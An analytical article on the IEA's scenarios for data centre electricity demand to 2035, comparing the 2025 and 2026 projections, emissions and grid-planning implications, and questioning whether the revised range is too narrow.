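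World data centre demand grew by 10% a year from 2015 to 2024, up from 3% a year in the previous decade, and the number of servers grew twice as fast as before. The IEA attributes part of the faster growth to accelerated servers, which use less energy per task but made new kinds of work possible.

Recent growth looks more like the years after 2015. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task had fallen tenfold across all of them, they would have done about 15 times as much work, but the number of users at major providers only tripled. Either each user asked for far more, partly through heavier tasks, or the tenfold gain applied to only part of the computing, which also includes training. Either way, efficiency did not keep total electricity use flat. The IEA acknowledges in its 2026 update that lower costs are encouraging wider use of AI, yet its High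 Efficiency Case still holds demand fixed. The saving in that case is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what these efficiency measures would achieve, especially the part from software and chips.

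## What the range from 700 to 1,720 TWh says about the pace of AI

In the April 2025 cases, the gap in electricity demand between Lift-Off and Headwinds grows from 595 TWh in 2030 to 1,012 TWh in 2035, which is more than Japan uses in a year. Demand in Lift-Off is 1.9 times that in Headwinds in 2030 and 2.4 times in 2035.

Average growth in data centre electricity demand, as of April 2025:

| Case | Growth per year, 2024–2030 | Growth per year, 2030–2035 | TWh added per year, 2024–2030 | TWh added per year, 2030–2035 |
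|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 20% | 6% | 141 | 91 |
| Base | 15% | 5% | 88 | 49 |
| High Efficiency | 11% | 4% | 63 | 36 |
| Headwinds | 8% | 1% | 42 | 8 |

The growth rate falls sharply after 2030 in every case, and in Lift-Off demand also rises by fewer terawatt-hours each year than before. If the Base Case kept its pre-2030 growth rate, demand would reach about 1,880 TWh in 2035, more than the 1,720 TWh in Lift-Off. Lift-Off at its own pre-2030 rate would reach about 3,200 TWh. Demand could therefore exceed the top of the range, which assumes that growth slows after 2030.

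Part of the slowdown may come from how the model works. Electricity use follows the stock of servers, which stops growing once retirements match deliveries. In the IEA's updated Base Case, the industry adds about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. If deliveries stayed at that level and each server lasted five years, the stock would level off at about 100 GW.

### Reading cases that have no probabilities

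The IEA calls the Base Case its central projection, but it does not assign probabilities to its cases or estimate how likely demand is to end up between 700 and 1,720 TWh. Demand could fall outside that range.

The IEA offers the cases for testing plans. A grid company that wants a new line in service by 2033, for example, may have to start work before anyone has ordered the servers the line will supply. It can use the cases to check whether the line would still be worth building if demand turned out much higher or lower.

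The range also mixes several kinds of uncertainty. Lift-Off and Headwinds change AI adoption and physical limits at the same time, so the gap between them does not measure uncertainty about AI alone. Several plausible combinations have no case at all:

| AI adoption | Chip supply and grid limits | Efficiency | IEA case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Largely overcome | About as in Base | Lift-Off |
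| As in Base | As in Base | Higher | High Efficiency |
| Slower | Tighter | About as in Base | Headwinds |
| Faster | Largely overcome | Higher | None |
| Faster | Tighter | About as in Base | None |
| Slower | Largely overcome | About as in Base | None |

The High Efficiency Case cuts Base Case demand in 2035 by 18.5%. If Lift-Off's faster adoption came with the same percentage cut, demand would be roughly 1,400 TWh, less than halfway from the Base Case to Lift-Off's 1,720 TWh. Someone who saw only that total would underestimate how widely people were using AI.

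The most important omission is probably a scenario with fast AI adoption and tight supply limits, because it resembles what has happened since the IEA designed its cases. Use of AI and spending on data centres grew very quickly in 2025, while chips, turbines and grid connections became harder to get. AI companies can respond to such shortages by raising prices, limiting how much customers use, or doing more with each kilowatt-hour. The shortages could then keep electricity demand moderate even if interest in AI is strong.

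### From electricity to AI

Even without these complications, total electricity demand would be a poor measure of AI progress. In the updated Base Case, AI-focused data centres (those with many accelerated servers) use about 465 TWh in 2030, only half of the total. The rest goes mostly to older kinds of computing, such as web hosting and business software.

Efficiency has an even larger effect on electricity demand. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen tenfold a year. At that rate, less than five months of improvement would offset the 2.4-fold difference between Lift-Off and Headwinds in 2035. Whole fleets of servers improve more slowly, but over ten years a modest error in the assumed rate of improvement could still change projected demand by more than the whole range between the scenarios.

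Electricity demand also depends on what AI is used for. The IEA estimated in 2025 that 100 TWh could produce about 4,250 trillion words of text or 950 million hours of video. At those rates, the 1,012 TWh gap in 2035 could produce about 14,000 words a day for every person in the world, but only about 70 minutes of video per person per year. The estimates came from tests of openly available models, and efficiency has improved a great deal since then. Still, the comparison suggests text alone is unlikely to account for the gap, while video or other energy-intensive uses could.

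The range also depends more on how much people use AI than on how quickly companies develop new models. The newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, points to the IEA's finding that most AI energy use has shifted from training to inference.

None of the four cases covers AI's effects on energy use elsewhere in the economy, which could be larger. The IEA used economic modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to estimate that AI could raise world economic output in 2035 by 1.3% to 3.8%, which would add 6 to 19 exajoules to energy demand. An exajoule is about 278 TWh, so the range of 700 to 1,720 TWh for data centres equals 2.5 to 6.2 exajoules. But wide use of existing AI tools to run factories, buildings and transport could save about 14 exajoules. The IEA considers both estimates much less certain than its data centre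 projections, and it does not add them together.

### What is at stake for electricity planners

Power plants must generate about a tenth more electricity than data centres consume, because plants use some of it themselves and grids lose some on the way. The IEA's 2025 cases therefore imply the following needs:

| Case | Generation for data centres in 2035 (TWh) | Carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 (million tonnes) |
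|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | nearly 2,000 | 475 |
| Base | 1,300 | 320 |
| High Efficiency | 1,100 | 265 |
| Headwinds | 790 | 215 |

In 2024, generation for data centres was about 460 TWh and the resulting emissions were about 180 million tonnes. In the three lower cases, emissions peak around or before 2030. In Lift-Off they stay near 475 million tonnes in the 2030s.

Renewables supply most of the additional electricity to 2035 in every case. But in Lift-Off, fossil fuels provide nearly half of the increase up to 2030, because long connection queues hold back new wind and solar farms.

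Gas and nuclear generation for data centres depend heavily on which case comes true. Gas generation grows by about 290 TWh to 2035 in Lift-Off, 175 TWh in the Base Case and roughly 70 TWh in Headwinds. Nuclear power varies more. It provides 16% to 18% of the electricity in the three higher cases, which include small modular reactors, a new type of plant that companies hope to make largely in factories. In Headwinds, investors do not build these reactors for data centres, and nuclear output for the sector barely rises above its 2024 level.

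Technology companies have become more interested in small modular reactors. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* (2026) reported that conditional agreements to buy power from them had grown from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. The 2025 Base Case includes only about 20 GW of new nuclear capacity for data centres between 2030 and 2035. Many of the agreements may not be fulfilled, especially if growth in AI slows before the first reactors open around 2030.

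The world's electricity system could absorb even the highest case. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) forecasts that annual consumption will rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, about twice the gap between Lift-Off and Headwinds in 2035. In 2035, data centres account for 4.4% of global electricity demand in Lift-Off and less than 2% in Headwinds.

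The wide range makes planning harder in some places than in others. In the Base Case, data centres account for about 5% of electricity demand growth in emerging economies to 2030, over 20% in advanced economies and nearly half in the United States. If a US utility builds for Lift-Off and demand follows Headwinds, its other customers may have to pay for plants and lines that nobody needs. If it builds too little, data centres will have to wait for power, or prices may rise.

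In 2025 the IEA expected emissions to fall to about 300 million tonnes by 2035 in its Base Case. In April 2026 it raised that projection to around 350 million tonnes. Its Base Case electricity demand for 2035 had not changed, so the increase implies a dirtier mix of power sources.

### The first year of results

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA described the increase as in line with its projections. If demand in each case had grown at a constant rate from 2024, the 2025 total would have been 501 TWh in Lift-Off, 477 in the Base Case, 463 in High Efficiency and 450 in Headwinds. The reported total was closest to the Base Case, but it is an estimate and the four figures span only about 50 TWh, so it cannot rule out any of the cases.

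To reach the original 2030 figures from 485 TWh, demand would have to grow by 21% a year in Lift-Off, 14% in the Base Case, 10% in High Efficiency and 7% in Headwinds.

Growth at AI-focused sites is harder to reconcile with the lower cases. Their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, to roughly 150 TWh, and this increase made up about 50 of the 69 TWh that all data centres added. The updated Base Case projects that their demand will slightly more than triple by 2030, growing by about 25% a year, so it already assumes that their growth rate will halve. If growth stayed at 50% a year, these sites would use more than 1,100 TWh in 2030, above the Base Case total for all data centres, but the shortage of memory chips alone makes that unlikely.

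### The April 2026 revision

The IEA changed its three sensitivity cases considerably in 2026:

| Case | 2030, as of April 2025 (TWh) | 2030, as of April 2026 (TWh) | 2035, as of April 2025 (TWh) | 2035, as of April 2026 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,008 | 1,719 | 1,637 |
| Base | 946 | 945 | 1,193 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 868 | 972 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 669 | 833 | 707 | 942 |

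The gap between the highest and lowest cases shrinks from 595 to 175 TWh in 2030, and from 1,012 to 695 TWh in 2035.

The IEA moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case in the near term because of physical limits and local opposition, but after 2030 Lift-Off now grows by about 10% a year instead of 6%. Shortages now hold back a boom for several years and then ease. Lift-Off therefore partly covers a combination the scenarios otherwise lack, fast adoption under tight limits.

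The agency also sees a possible "even higher upside case after 2030", as suppliers remove bottlenecks and energy-intensive uses of AI spread, but none of its cases models this yet. Lift-Off demand in 2035 is 82 TWh lower than in the previous version, because faster growth after 2030 does not fully make up for the lower starting point.

The IEA's text and data tables are inconsistent on Headwinds. The text describes the two lower cases as "largely unchanged", except that they diverge from the Base Case somewhat later, and repeats the old range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035. The tables raise Headwinds by 164 TWh in 2030 and 235 TWh in 2035, and give a 2035 range of 942 to 1,637 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in* follows the text and calls the near-term cut to Lift-Off the only significant revision. The new Headwinds figures for each type of site add up to the new totals, so a typing error in the tables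 is unlikely. The old range in the text is more likely a leftover from 2025.

The increase in the Headwinds figures comes from enterprise sites, which use 144 TWh more in 2035 than in the earlier version, and colocation sites, which use 93 TWh more. Hyperscale sites use 292 TWh, compared with 293 TWh before, so faster growth of the big AI companies does not explain the increase. Enterprise use is even higher than in the Base Case, and the average PUE is 1.25 instead of 1.20. In the new Headwinds Case, firms keep more of their computing in inefficient buildings of their own. Demand also rises by 13% in the five years after 2030, whereas it levelled off in the earlier version.

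### Is the new range too narrow?

The IEA kept its Base Case near 950 TWh in its update because financing and physical limits will slow construction, and because developers will never complete many of the projects in connection queues. The obvious argument that this is too low is the surge in investment and planned projects, which the IEA acknowledged seems to call for a higher Base Case.

This answers the argument about planned projects, but not the one about server shipments. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's US projection for 2030 is 223 TWh above the IEA's, a difference larger than the whole gap between the revised world cases. The laboratory's projection implies a world total of about 1,170 TWh, well above the revised Lift-Off Case. Even its variant with fewer accelerator shipments would give a world total of about 1,100 TWh.

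Other evidence suggests that the IEA's projections could be too high. Its Base Case has electricity use at enterprise sites growing from 115 TWh in 2025 to 213 TWh in 2030, and the revised Headwinds Case has it reaching 255 TWh. But Synergy Research Group found that enterprise capacity had stayed roughly constant for years. If enterprise use remained at its 2025 level and none of the work moved elsewhere, Headwinds demand in 2030 would be about 693 TWh, close to the original 669 TWh. The true effect would be smaller, because some work would move and companies are starting to install their own AI servers. Still, most of the increase from the original Headwinds figure depends on growth that Synergy's data do not yet show.

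Planners looking at 2030 have good reason to keep the wider 2025 range in mind. The revised cases rightly reflect the shortage of chips and grid connections, but their spread of 175 TWh is narrower than the shipment data and the figures for enterprise sites can justify.

When the IEA published its annual *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026, it warned that data centre demand could double by 2030, Euronews reported. Double the 2025 level would be 970 TWh, between the revised Base and Lift-Off Cases. Those two cases are now only 63 TWh apart in 2030, so an accurate figure for that year may not show which one the world is following. The difference would become clear only in the early 2030s, after planners have had to commit to many of the power plants and lines they will need by 2035.
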